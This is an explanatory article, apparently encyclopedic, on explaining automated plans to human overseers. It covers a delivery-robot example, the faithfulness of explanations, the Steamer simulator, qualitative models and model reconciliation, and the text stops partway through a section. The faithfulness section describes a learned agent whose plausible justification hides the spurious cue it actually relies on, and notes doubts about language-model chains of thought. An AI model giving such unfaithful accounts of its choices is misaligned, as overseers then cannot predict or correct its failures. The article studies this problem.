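# Explaining an AI system's plans to human overseers with diagrams, qualitative models and other accounts

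## What it means to explain a plan to the person overseeing it

Explainable planning is a field of artificial intelligence research on how to tell people what an automated system is about to do and why. Those people are often overseers, who must approve, monitor, correct or stop the system. Overseers at control stations are usually called operators. Since the late 1970s, researchers have built explanations into medical advice programs, a simulator of a ship's steam plant, robots, a Mars rover's scheduler, game-playing programs and language models. These systems are engineered very differently, but the same few terms apply to all of them.

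### Terms, with a delivery robot

Suppose a hospital robot is at the ground-floor pharmacy with one parcel of medicines for Ward A and one for Ward B. Both wards are upstairs, and the robot has to return to the pharmacy afterwards. The lift takes one minute and one unit of battery charge each way, but it is out of order today. The ramp goes to the same landing and takes four minutes and three units each way. Upstairs, corridors run from the landing to Ward A, from Ward A to Ward B and from Ward B back to the landing, and each takes one minute and one unit. The battery holds ten units and has eight in it. The only charger is at the pharmacy, and a full charge takes six minutes.

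A *planner* is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state to a goal. The *plan* is the sequence it returns. Here the plan is to charge, load both parcels, climb the ramp, deliver to Ward A, deliver to Ward B and come down, which takes 17 minutes. The *planning model* is the description of states, actions, effects and costs that the planner uses. It includes every figure in the previous paragraph. In *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) write a planning problem as Π. Its central part is a function δ that takes an action and a state and returns the next state and a cost, δ(a, s) = (s′, c). A planning algorithm takes Π and a required property, such as the lowest total cost, and returns a plan with that property.

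A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. The robot can be in 792 states, given four places, eleven battery levels, three conditions for each of the two parcels (on the shelf, aboard or delivered) and a lift that either works or does not. A single plan covers far fewer states, but a policy still gives the robot an action if the lift comes back into service halfway through the round. A *learned agent* gets its policy from training, for example on thousands of simulated deliveries, and stores it in a neural network. Its developers may never have entered the fact that the ramp uses three units of battery.

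A *schematic* is a diagram that shows parts and their relations but leaves out physical detail. Here, it could be four boxes for the places, with lines between them and a cross through the lift. A *qualitative model* describes cause and effect and directions of change without exact numbers, as in "more climbing leaves less charge, and less charge means an earlier stop at the charger". A *mental model* is what a person believes about how the system and its surroundings work. For example, the pharmacist, who is the overseer here, may believe that the lift works.

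### The plan, the model and the algorithm

The pharmacist sees a robot sitting at the charger with its battery four-fifths full and asks why. An answer could describe the plan, which is to charge, visit Ward A and then Ward B, and be back in 17 minutes. It could instead describe the planning model, in which the lift is out of order and a round trip by the ramp takes more charge than the battery has. Or it could describe the algorithm, whose search first tried leaving with eight units of charge, reached a state with too little charge for the descent, and backtracked to try charging first.

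Chakraborti and colleagues match these answers to readers. An account of the algorithm suits a programmer debugging the search. Most research on explaining plans to users works from the model instead, because anyone who has the model can check a plan's properties without knowing how the planner found it. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) gives another reason to leave out the algorithm. Many planners choose actions using a heuristic, which estimates the remaining distance to the goal from a simplified version of the problem. The estimate means nothing to a user, and translating it into plain English tends to produce "because it got me closer to the goal", which doesn't explain the choice. Planning models are easier to share. By convention among planning researchers, they contain "axioms, not advice", meaning that they record what each action does and leave out hints on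 how to solve the problem. The pharmacist can therefore check the entry for the ramp without knowing anything about search.

A learned agent may have no entry to check, so whoever explains its behaviour has to examine the network itself or build a separate model for the reader. That model can be clear and still wrong about the agent.

The expert systems of the 1970s, programs that applied specialists' rules to individual cases, produced explanations by translating their own code, or a trace of its execution, into English. In 1981 Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* described the limits of this method in the Digitalis Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of a heart drug which is poisonous in excess. The program could report that it multiplied the dose by 0.75 when a patient's serum calcium was above 10. It could not give the reason, which is that raised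 calcium, like the drug, makes parts of the heart other than its normal pacemaker more likely to set the beat. The programmers had used that fact when they wrote the code, but the code could run without it. When Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program in 1979 and ask questions aloud, their questions included requests for this kind of justification. The program's explanations also mixed record-keeping with the medicine. In its account of a thyroid check, three of the four steps that followed a positive finding only updated lists. Swartout's own system, XPLAIN, used an automatic programmer to write the advisor from a model of the medical facts and a set of treatment principles. It recorded how each step of the code had come from a goal, and drew its justifications from that record.

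### Two gaps between the overseer and the planner

According to Chakraborti and colleagues, a competent overseer may find a good plan puzzling and need an explanation either because she cannot compute as far as the planner or because she believes different facts.

Suppose the pharmacist knows that the lift is out of order but has not added up the journey. The ramp, the three stretches of corridor and the ramp again take nine units of charge, and the battery has eight. She and the planner start from the same problem, Π, but only the planner has worked out the plan, so she needs to be shown the sum. If she instead thinks the lift is working, she is reasoning correctly about a different problem, Πᴴ in the survey's notation, in which the round takes five units and five minutes and the stop at the charger wastes time. She then needs to be told that the lift is out of order, because telling her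 that the robot needs nine units will only persuade her that its arithmetic is faulty.

Several techniques help with the limits on how much an overseer can compute. A program can explain why an action is in the plan by tracing a chain from that action to the goal. For example, charging fills the battery, and the robot needs enough charge to come back down the ramp. In a long plan, an action can come well before the step that depends on it. Fox and colleagues cite a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon, because by the evening peak the load would have left no room for the change.

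Other questions name an alternative, and an answer to "why this and not that?" is called a contrastive explanation. Fox and colleagues propose running the plan up to the point where the person disagrees, inserting the person's action, and letting the planner continue from there. The result should show that the alternative fails or is no better. However, the planner may simply undo the inserted action. If the pharmacist insists that the robot climb the ramp before charging, the quickest continuation is to turn round at the landing, go back down, charge and start again, which takes 25 minutes in total. Comparing this with the original 17 minutes is valid, but it is probably not the comparison she wanted. If she meant that the robot should deliver to Ward A first and charge afterwards, the plan takes 26 minutes, and she has to be able to add that requirement. A person can also ask why there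 is no plan. With the charger broken as well, the robot could not deliver both parcels and get back. A useful answer then gives a change in the starting facts that would make the problem solvable. In this case, five units would be enough if the lift were repaired.

Model reconciliation addresses differences of belief with an explanation that corrects the relevant differences between the overseer's mental model and the planning model. The survey describes correcting the person's model to match the planner's, but an overseer also has to allow for errors in the planner's model. If an engineer repaired the lift at noon and no one updated the robot, the pharmacist is right and the plan wastes twelve minutes. She could notice the outdated entry from an explanation that mentions the lift, but not from one that gives only the total of nine units.

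### Faithfulness

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes the process that produced the behaviour. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu in which a correct argument for an answer is independent of how a system reached it, a distinction that matters for plans.

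A sound argument for a plan can be a false account of how the agent chose it. Suppose a learned agent replaces the robot's planner. In every training run with a broken lift, a yellow warning board stood in front of the doors, and the agent learned to charge whenever it saw the board. Today the board is out and the agent charges. The best argument for charging is still that the round needs nine units and the battery has eight. Anyone can check that argument, but it doesn't describe how the agent chose, because the network does no such calculation. If the lift fails one day and no one puts out the board, the agent will set off with eight units, take the ramp, and start back down with two units left for a descent that needs three. An overseer who thought the agent had reasoned from the arithmetic would have had no reason to watch for this failure.

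How much faithfulness matters depends on the decision the overseer is making. She can approve this one round with only a justification that she can check against true facts, but before letting the robot run unattended next week, she needs to know what its choices depend on. An explanation drawn from a conventional planner's model is faithful about the inputs, because the planner did use the costs it cites, but it leaves out the order in which the planner searched the options. There is similar doubt about the faithfulness of a language model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering or acting.

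Testing for faithfulness is difficult because no one can observe the decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. One such test removes whatever the explanation marks as important and checks whether the decision changes. In the robot's case, an experimenter could remove the board but leave the lift broken and the battery at eight. If the agent no longer charges, the explanation in terms of battery units fails. Jacovi and Goldberg describe another common assumption, that two systems make the same decisions if and only if they reason in the same way. The planner and the learned agent show how fragile this assumption is in practice, since they agree on every day that anyone has tested. Jacovi and Goldberg also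 argue that strict faithfulness is probably out of reach, because an explanation approximates the process and so loses information. They propose grading explanations by how faithful they are, for which tasks and on which inputs.

### How studies measure success

The most direct test of understanding is task prediction, in which people who have seen explanations must say what the system will do next. In forward simulation, a version that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, people try to give the system's output from the input and the explanation, without access to the system. What such a study can detect depends on the test cases. If researchers ask about a broken lift with the board in place, they cannot distinguish the pharmacist who believes in the arithmetic from one who knows about the board.

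Another measure is whether overseers accept good advice and reject bad. Studies have to report the two separately, because overall accuracy doesn't show whether an overseer catches faults. Suppose an overseer reviews twenty plans, four of which contain a fault. If she approves everything, she is right sixteen times but catches no faults. A colleague who approves thirteen of the sound plans and stops three of the faulty ones is also right sixteen times. The tendency to go along with a machine's output is called automation bias, and it can be large. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament ruptures from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

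European law addresses the same concern. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) summarises Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring that overseers of high-risk systems be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Langer and colleagues point out that an auditor could check compliance cheaply with a list (there is a stop button, the overseer has had training) without learning whether the oversight works. The auditor could instead have overseers monitor a system for a set time and count the errors they detect and correctly override.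 That takes expertise and money, and the results may not carry over to another workplace.

Studies also ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation, how much they trust the system, and how much mental effort the task took. Workload matters because an overseer watching six robots cannot read a page about each, and satisfaction matters because people may not read explanations they dislike. But high trust is desirable only if the system deserves it. The pharmacist who trusts the learned agent more after hearing about the nine units is worse off than before. Satisfaction has the same weakness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) observes that an explanation can convince people even when the system was wrong or the explanation is unfaithful. Chakraborti and colleagues let the exchange of questions and answers run until the person is satisfied, which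 is a reasonable place to stop but does not establish what the person has understood.

An explanation that improves users' decisions may still be false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights the words on which a language system supposedly based its answer. The program highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon find the highlighted words more convincing than the highlighted punctuation, so they rely on the system when they should and make better decisions, although every highlight is false. To find out whether an explanation describes the system, a researcher has to intervene on the system itself.

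## Steamer: diagrams and qualitative models of a ship's steam plant

A warship's steam plant has hundreds of parameters, and its pumps, valves and gauges are spread across several compartments. In the early 1980s the US Navy could not give its engineers enough practice at running one. Stevens, Roberts and colleagues (1982) calculated the shortage for the Atlantic fleet in *Project STEAMER*. The fleet had 663 watch sections, teams of about eight who run a fireroom and engine room together. Because more than half of the personnel changed every year, 332 sections needed training annually. Each section needed three weeks on the Navy's full-scale simulator, a physical mock-up of the engineering spaces with a computer model behind it. One simulator could train 17 sections a year, so the fleet would have needed 20 simulators, each costing about nine million dollars and requiring 21 senior instructors.

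Steamer was intended as a cheaper alternative to the full-scale simulator. Jim Hollan and Mike Williams conceived it at the Navy Personnel Research and Development Center, and the main contractor was a team under Albert Stevens at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The team translated the simulator's mathematical model into the programming language Lisp and replaced the mock-up with animated diagrams on a colour screen. They expected a computer able to run Steamer to cost about ten thousand dollars by 1985.

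### What the diagrams showed

The top-level view of the engine room had only about twenty components. When a student changed the throttle setting, this changed the turbine speed and the flow into the hotwell, a tank that collects condensed steam. Pumps were green when running and red when off, and animation inside the pipes showed the rate of flow. The student could open other views from a menu, and the team eventually drew almost a hundred of them. Some reproduced the gauge boards of a real ship, and others were schematics of a single subsystem.

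The lubricating-oil schematic shows what a student could learn from such a view. The main engine's bearings need oil under pressure, and the engine drives one of the pumps that supply it. If the student closes the throttle, the shaft slows and the oil pressure falls. A sensor at the bearing furthest from the pumps then switches on a standby pump. The student can make the standby pump fail, repeat the exercise and watch the emergency pump take over. If the shaft speeds up again while the electric pumps are still running, the pressure climbs and a valve opens to return oil to the sump. On a ship, nobody can watch the whole sequence because the parts are in different places and most are opaque.

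A realistic picture of the engine room would have had the same difficulty. *Graphical Interfaces for Simulation* (1986) explains that a schematic can bring scattered parts into one view, leave out detail, show flows inside a component and add indicators that the real plant lacks. Hollan, Hutchins and colleagues tried to draw the plant as experts seem to picture it when they reason about it. Someone worried about a bearing needs to follow the oil from pump to bearing to sump, and knowing where the pump is in the room helps little.

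Hollan and colleagues call an interface direct when its language matches the way a person thinks about the task, which a mouse and a good screen do not guarantee. They also draw on an argument by Rumelhart and other psychologists that people solve hard problems by turning them into kinds they handle well, such as recognising a pattern or anticipating the result of an action. A moving diagram that responds to a click allows both. Hollan and colleagues call these ideas presuppositions of their approach, and the ideas are best read as design principles with some basis in psychology.

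The diagrams also showed the simulation's values only indirectly. Whether a component counts as "on" can depend on many variables, so the programmers wrote routines they called taps to translate the model's values into the state of each icon. A mistake in a tap would have produced a clear diagram of a state the model had not computed.

### Trials at Navy schools

In March 1982 the team set up a prototype for a week at the Surface Warfare Officers School in Newport, Rhode Island. Instructors, training managers and senior officers spent one to ten hours with it, three on average, while the researchers asked questions and took notes, according to a later *Project STEAMER* report (Stevens and Hutchins, 1983). The school's staff had orders to ignore the pretty colours and give an honest appraisal. All their comments were still positive, and one said, "If we had this, we could make everyone a lot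 smarter."

The instructors' use of the system is better evidence than their praise. In one exercise the pressure dropped in the gland seals, where steam keeps air from leaking in around the turbine shaft. An instructor guessed that the condenser was losing vacuum, confirmed this in another view, and went back to repair the fault. Another time, a group argued over whether the vacuum was falling too slowly. They settled it when they noticed that the throttle was only about a third open, so the vacuum should fall slowly. People who knew steam plants could evidently reason about the simulated one much as they would about a real one.

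These evaluations did not measure learning, the users were mostly experts, and the evaluators belonged to the project. The report mentions a controlled experiment then in progress at Great Lakes, Illinois, where instructors were using Steamer to teach both experienced sailors and beginners. The Navy eventually had the system in three schools, at Newport, Great Lakes and Coronado, California. Hutchins later judged on his project page, *Steamer*, that the system's effect on Navy instruction was "probably modest" and its effect on interface design considerable.

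### Qualitative models

A schematic lets a student see that the oil pressure falls after the throttle closes, but the student has to work out why. The team meant to add an automated tutor that would explain such things, and they built a prototype that could explain the behaviour of one component, a steam reducing valve, but the work went little further. Forbus (1991), who had worked on Steamer, recalls in *Towards Tutor Compilers* that the main system offered no qualitative explanations and that only a few modules used qualitative techniques. Those techniques were primitive at the time, and it was very hard to tell from the simulator's code which parts of the plant it modelled and how accurately.

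That problem resembles the one Swartout found in the Digitalis Advisor, whose code adjusted a dose but did not contain the medical reason for doing so. Forbus (1997), in *Using Qualitative Physics*, describes it as typical of simulations, where the designer needs a conceptual understanding of the process to write the software but users can access that understanding only very indirectly. A qualitative model represents that understanding explicitly.

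To build a qualitative model of a water tank with a valve on the inlet and another on the drain, the modeller first lists the quantities: the two valve openings, the inflow, the outflow, the amount of water and its level. The modeller describes each quantity as rising, falling or steady, and gives sizes only as comparisons, such as "the inflow is greater than the outflow" or "the level is below the rim".

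The modeller then adds the direct influences, which change a quantity over time. Inflow adds to the amount of water and outflow takes away from it. In qualitative process theory, which Forbus published in 1984, the notation for these is I+(amount, inflow) and I−(amount, outflow). Between them they state that

rate of change of amount = inflow − outflow.

The other links are qualitative proportionalities, which don't include figures. If nothing else changes, more water means a higher level, a higher level means more outflow, and opening a valve further increases the flow through it. These links differ from direct influences because a constant inflow can keep raising the level for an hour, whereas a constant level with a fixed drain produces only a constant outflow.

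Suppose the inflow and outflow balance, and an operator opens the inlet further. The inflow rises to a new steady value above the outflow, so the amount of water increases. This raises the water level and the outflow, which narrows the gap between the two flows.

To find the possible behaviours, the modeller looks for the comparisons that could change next. The outflow could rise to match the inflow, so that the level stops rising and the tank is in balance again. The level could also reach the rim first, and then the tank overflows. A complete list also includes the case where both happen at the same moment. The model does not determine which of these outcomes will occur, but it does rule out others. For example, if the valves are left alone, the level cannot rise for a while and then sink back to where it started.

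Which outcome occurs depends on the numbers. If each centimetre of depth holds ten litres, and the outflow in litres per minute is half the level in centimetres, then an inflow of 20 litres per minute holds the level steady at 40 centimetres. If the operator raises the inflow to 30, the level climbs towards 60 centimetres, where the outflow is also 30. In a tank one metre deep the level settles there, but a tank 50 centimetres deep overflows after about 14 minutes. The same qualitative model covers both tanks, and any drain whose outflow increases with depth, whatever the formula. Steamer's hotwell works in much this way. An instructor could shut off its pumps, let the level rise and restart one pump, and the class would see the flow change as the level dropped and then stabilised. This happens because the flow through the pump depends on the depth of water above it.

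If an operator opens both valves at once on the balanced tank at 40 centimetres, the greater inflow pushes the level up and the greater outflow pushes it down. The model includes both increases but not their sizes, so it allows the level to rise, fall or stay steady. If the inflow goes to 30 litres per minute and the outflow to 25, the level starts to rise at half a centimetre per minute. If both go to 30, it stays where it is. If the inflow goes to 30 and the outflow to 36, it starts to fall at 0.6 centimetres per minute. The model represents all three cases identically, so an operator who asked whether the tank might overflow would learn only that it might. Knowing which flow is larger would be enough to tell her which way the level is moving, even without exact figures.

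Opposing influences are common in real plants, and safety sometimes depends on the size of each. When Stevens and Hutchins asked instructors at Newport which subjects gave students trouble, one answer was the natural circulation of water in a boiler. Heating drives the circulation, but friction and other losses resist it, and they grow with the square of the circulation rate. More heat increases circulation only up to a point, beyond which the boiler's tubes can be damaged. Navy boilers cannot burn enough fuel to reach that point at normal operating pressure, but they can at the lower pressures that may occur in an emergency. An operator could use a model that includes only the direction of each influence to identify the two and understand why they compete, but not to determine whether a particular boiler has passed that point.

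### Self-explanatory simulations

Forbus and Brian Falkenhainer combined the two kinds of model in what they called self-explanatory simulations. A compiler called SIMGEN starts from a qualitative theory of the relevant physics, a library of equation fragments and a description of the particular device, including the assumptions behind the model. It works out the device's possible qualitative states and the transitions between them, then writes a numerical simulator with the right equations for each state. For example, water heating in a can needs different equations from water boiling in it, so the program includes tests that detect the change. The causal links determine the order in which the program updates its variables.

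Forbus illustrates the result with a can of water on a stove. After running the simulation, the user can ask what was happening at any moment. Asked about the situation at 100 seconds, the program replies that heat is flowing from the stove to the water. Asked for the temperature of the steam, it replies that there is no such temperature yet, whereas an ordinary program might print whatever number was stored there. Asked what happens next, it replies that the water reaches its boiling temperature at 238.6 seconds and starts to boil. It can also describe the only other possible outcome, in which the water reaches the temperature of the stove first and nothing further happens.

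The numerical part of the model determines that boiling occurs and when, while the qualitative part identifies the start of boiling as an event, its cause and what could have happened instead. For example, if water enters a tank at 30 litres per minute and the outflow has just changed to 25, the level could rise or fall as far as the qualitative part can determine. A numerical run would show it climbing from 40 centimetres and settling at 48. The qualitative account would add that the level climbs because more water is entering than leaving, and that it could have fallen with a wider drain.

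Having both a qualitative and a numerical model also helps to catch mistakes. If a user models a block on a spring and enters the spring constant with the wrong sign, the spring pushes the block away from its resting point instead of back toward it. The numbers then conflict with the qualitative expectation, and the program flags the constant for correction.

These explanations are faithful to the simulator because the causal model that supplies them also determined the equations, whereas a commentary added afterwards may not be. Swartout's XPLAIN had a similar advantage. *Qualitative Modeling in Education* (Bredeweg and Forbus, 2003) describes explanations tied directly to how the software derived a particular result. How faithful the simulator is to the can of water depends on the physics that someone entered. If a heat leak were missing, the prediction and its explanation would be consistent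 with each other but both wrong.

The main obstacle was size, because the number of qualitative states tends to grow exponentially with the size of the device. In 1991 the compiler could handle only small examples, and Forbus thought that a trainer as large as Steamer would need a breakthrough. Teaching basic science was a more manageable use. *Self-Explanatory Simulators for Middle-School Science Education* describes software that lets pupils ask why a value holds and follow the answer down to physical laws. The simulations also did not directly explain the purpose of a component, such as why the designer had installed a second pump, although they could show what the pump did to the pressure.

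### Explaining the automation as well as the plant

The scheme in *Model-based explanation of plant knowledge* (Huuskonen, 1997), developed at VTT, Finland's technical research centre, treats purpose separately. Huuskonen drew on studies of power plants, steel mills, paper factories and the control systems of physics experiments at CERN, near Geneva. In one case from CERN, a plotter ran out of ink and set off alarm number 15 at four in the morning. The written procedure seemed to suggest that the magnet's cooling system might shut down, so the physics student on shift telephoned the control expert, who drove in for a quarter of an hour to deal with it.

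The student had a procedure to follow and an expert to call, but he could not find out what the alarm meant. Huuskonen sorts plant staff's questions by the kind of knowledge needed to answer them and by whether they concern the physical process, the automation that controls it, or the support systems that advise staff, such as a program that diagnoses faults. The questions below are adapted from his examples.

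| Kind of knowledge | Physical process | Automation | Support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual: what is there? | Where does this pipe go? | Does this measurement have an alarm? | Who wrote this rule? |
| Functional: how does it work? | Why does the flow drop when I start the pump? | Why won't this motor start? | How did it decide that the bearing is faulty? |
| Strategic: why is it like this? | Why are there two pumps in parallel? | What is this interlock for? | Why is it asking me this? |

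Steamer's schematics mainly help with factual and functional questions about the process. Self-explanatory simulations give more detailed answers to the functional ones. Answering strategic questions requires the designers' reasons, which a better display cannot supply if they were never recorded. Huuskonen found that these reasons were often missing from the plants because the design tools of the time had no place for them.

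The questions about automation are the most relevant to an overseer of automated systems. Huuskonen quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's observation that automation frees operators from knowing the details of a process until it fails, when they need those details. His group's Lepo prototype explains programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run start-up sequences, interlocks and alarms. Diagrams and source files may belong to an older version of the program, so for one make of controller Lepo can read the binary code that the controller executes. It turns the code into a network of logic gates and combines this with logged signals from the plant. When an operator asks why an output is on, Lepo works backwards through the gates to the inputs responsible. An operator should be able to learn, without reading the logic, that a machine has stopped because its loading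 sequence is waiting for a signal that a pallet is coming.

Tracing every connection could produce an unreadable answer. Huuskonen measured the problem in a paper winder's control program, which had about 1,500 nodes. Within one execution cycle, nearly 90 per cent of the outputs depended on fewer than 80 nodes, and almost two thirds on fewer than 20. Feedback from one cycle to the next makes the search larger, so Lepo takes shortcuts. Some are safe, such as ignoring the inputs that are off when an OR gate is on, since they cannot be the reason. Others are guesses, such as first checking the inputs that changed just before the output did, which assumes that events close together in time are cause and effect. Huuskonen accepts that an explanation may therefore leave out an input that mattered. Such an explanation can mislead even though it is drawn from the exact code in the controller.

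Even so, an engineer can settle any dispute about a logic controller by reading its program, or about Steamer's plant by reading its equations. When the oil pressure drops, a standby pump starts because someone wired a sensor to it. The pump does not compare starting with waiting, and it has no goal that could be mistaken. An overseer of the hospital robot has to ask about the robot's goals and the alternatives it considered. A qualitative model of its battery and the ramp would show the pharmacist that more climbing leaves less charge, which is true of any robot in that building, but not what this robot was trying to achieve or why it preferred charging first to leaving at once. Designers of drone control stations face this difficulty when they have to display what the automation intends as well as the state of the aircraft. A learned agent may have no written account of its choices to display,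 and researchers who wanted a causal graph for agents that play StarCraft II had to fit one to the agents' behaviour.

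## A search-and-rescue robot that corrects its supervisor's beliefs

After an earthquake, a rescue team may send a robot into a damaged building while its supervisor stays outside with the floor plan. Rubble has blocked some corridors, and collapsed walls have opened new routes. The robot detects these changes as it moves, so it is soon planning its route with a newer map than the supervisor has. When it skips a corridor she believes is open and takes a longer one, she is in the same position as the pharmacist who thought the lift worked.

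Sending the supervisor the robot's whole map would distract her from directing the rest of the operation, and most of the changes have nothing to do with the route that puzzles her. Researchers at Arizona State University proposed a more selective method called model reconciliation. The program in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) searches for a small set of corrections that would make the robot's plan look best to her too.

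### Which corrections are enough

Call the robot's planning model Π and the supervisor's version of it Πᴴ. The cost of a plan π in the robot's model is C(π, Π), and C*(Π) is the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal in that model. The robot's plan, π*, is optimal in its own model, so C(π*, Π) = C*(Π). In the supervisor's model, the same plan either costs more than some alternative or does not work at all. An explanation is a set of corrections E that removes this disagreement:

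C(π*, Πᴴ + E) = C*(Πᴴ + E)

Every correction in E must bring her model closer to the robot's. To find possible corrections, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) breaks both models down into elementary statements, such as that a corridor is open at the start, that an action requires a certain condition, or that it has a certain cost. Any statement that appears in only one model is a possible correction.

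Suppose four routes lead to a trapped survivor. The supervisor believes that route A uses 10 units of battery charge, B 17, C 14 and D 30. In fact, rubble blocks both A and D, though nobody intended to use D. Route B is clear and uses only 12 units, and the robot takes it. Route C has a shortcut through a fallen wall, which saves 3 units, and a locked door, which takes 2 units to force, so it uses 13 in total. The robot's model therefore differs from the supervisor's in five facts, and her view of the routes depends on which of those facts she learns.

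| Facts she learns | A | B | C | Best route in her view | Best route if she then hears of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 17 | 14 | A | A |
| B is clear | 10 | 12 | 14 | A | A |
| A is blocked, B is clear | none | 12 | 14 | B | C, at 11 |
| A is blocked, B is clear, C has a locked door | none | 12 | 16 | B | B, since C costs 13 |
| All five | none | 12 | 13 | B | B |

A *plan patch explanation* corrects only the facts about actions in the robot's plan. Here that means telling the supervisor that B is clear, but this isn't enough because she still believes she could send the robot down A for 10. No other single fact is enough either. The only pair of facts that works is that A is blocked and B is clear. This pair is the *minimally complete explanation*, the shortest set of corrections that makes the robot's plan optimal in her model.

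However, another true fact can undermine this two-fact explanation. If a firefighter mentions the shortcut an hour later, the supervisor will subtract 3 from 14 and conclude that the robot should have taken C. Adding the locked door to the original explanation prevents this. These three facts form a *minimally monotonic explanation*, the shortest set that keeps the plan optimal in her eyes whatever further true corrections she hears. It leaves out the shortcut. The full list of five facts, or *model patch explanation*, is equally stable and requires no search, but it includes the rubble on D.

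In this example the stable explanation contains the shorter one, but it does not always. Sreedharan and colleagues give the case of Fetch, a warehouse-style robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A person who knows none of this sees no reason for the robot to tuck its arm. Telling her that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to justify the action. But if she later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, she will expect a separate crouch to lower it, and the plan will puzzle her again. The stable explanation tells her that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it, and leaves out the requirement that the arm be tucked.

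The two-fact explanation justifies the plan without describing the planner's comparison. The planner compared B at 12 with C at 13, and the figure for C includes both the shortcut and the door.

### Searching for the explanation

Five differences make 32 possible sets of corrections. The program finds the minimally complete explanation by starting from the supervisor's model and trying the smallest sets first. It checks the empty set, the five single facts and at most ten pairs to find the pair about A and B. It finds the minimally monotonic explanation by starting from the robot's model and withholding facts. B remains the best route if the program withholds the shortcut, the rubble on D, or both. Withholding any of the other three facts makes A or C look better, so the program can skip every larger set of withheld facts that includes one of them. The explanation consists of those three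 facts.

Twenty differences would make more than a million sets. Each check is also a planning problem, because the program has to find the lowest-cost plan in the altered model. Starting with facts about the robot's plan and the plan the supervisor currently expects can save time. Sreedharan and colleagues also propose a faster check that never computes the best plan. An explanation passes if the robot's plan works in the altered model, every action in it contributes something, and either the plan's cost has fallen or the supervisor's expected plan no longer works. But an explanation can pass this check without being complete. Telling the supervisor only that A is blocked would pass, since B works and her expected route doesn't, but she would still prefer C at 14 to B at 17.

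*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) turns the search into a problem in logic. A program using this method finds groups of statements whose removal would stop the conclusion from following, then picks the smallest set that includes at least one statement from every group. In the damaged building, the conclusion that B is best would no longer follow if any one of three statements were removed: the fact about A, the fact about B or the locked door. The program therefore picks the same three statements as before.

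### What people did with the corrections

The definitions assume a supervisor who always finds the optimal route on whatever map she has. In a second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) ran two studies with a simulated rescue robot to test whether real people respond to corrections as the theory predicts.

In one study, students played the robot. They saw an up-to-date map with a plan drawn on it, next to a teammate's outdated map, and marked up the teammate's map to show that the plan was correct and optimal. Each student explained 12 plans. Twelve students had no further instructions and mostly listed every difference between the maps. Another ten had to use as little information as possible, and most of their answers were minimally complete explanations. So people can give short explanations, but these students mostly didn't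 unless told to, at least with small maps and no time limit.

The students mostly agreed that map corrections were necessary for explaining a plan, but were less sure they were sufficient. Many added written comments, and some compared the plan's cost with an alternative's. The experimenters had shown everyone how to annotate a map beforehand, so the study doesn't show that people would choose to explain plans by correcting maps. This limits the claim in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) that map-based studies showed people considered such explanations necessary.

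In the other study, 27 participants played the supervisor. For each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's plan and judged whether it was optimal or merely workable. They could first ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one. They lost 5 points for asking for an explanation and none for skipping a map. They also believed that they would lose 400 points for accepting a plan that could not work, although the set contained no such plans. Participants received ten dollars, plus up to ten more for high scores.

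People who asked for an explanation usually judged the plan correctly. They also noticed when a plan patch explanation showed only that the plan would work. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that they trusted the robot more.

These results show that people can read corrections on a map and draw the right conclusion. They are weaker evidence about oversight, because the robot's map was always right and its plans always worked. Participants therefore had no chance to catch a dangerous plan, and were never wrong to trust the robot more. There was also no comparison group judging the same plans without access to explanations. The numbers need some care, because 27 people with 12 maps each make 324 cases, but the 2018 paper reports 382 in which a plan needed explaining.

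The requests for explanations fitted the theory less well. About a third of the time, participants asked for an explanation of a plan that was already optimal on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attributed this to the penalties, which encouraged caution, and to the effort of working out the best route. The published version of *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, adds that about 40 per cent of the time people did not ask when their map showed a better plan. They had probably not noticed it. Overseers will not ask about a puzzling plan if they cannot tell that it is puzzling, so a system that waits for questions will leave some false beliefs uncorrected.

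A robot can also avoid explaining itself by doing what the supervisor expects, which researchers call *explicable planning*. In the study, the robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Plans that matched the participants' expectations needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. The robot can make the same compromise in the building with four routes. If the supervisor learns only that A is blocked, she will expect the robot to take C. That route actually uses 13 units of charge, one more than B, but she has one fewer fact to learn.

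### Diagrams against text

The rescue studies all used maps, so they could not show whether the maps helped. Most other model reconciliation programs presented their corrections as text, often in the formal language of the planning model. *VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2021) compared diagrams with text in a study of 200 people recruited online.

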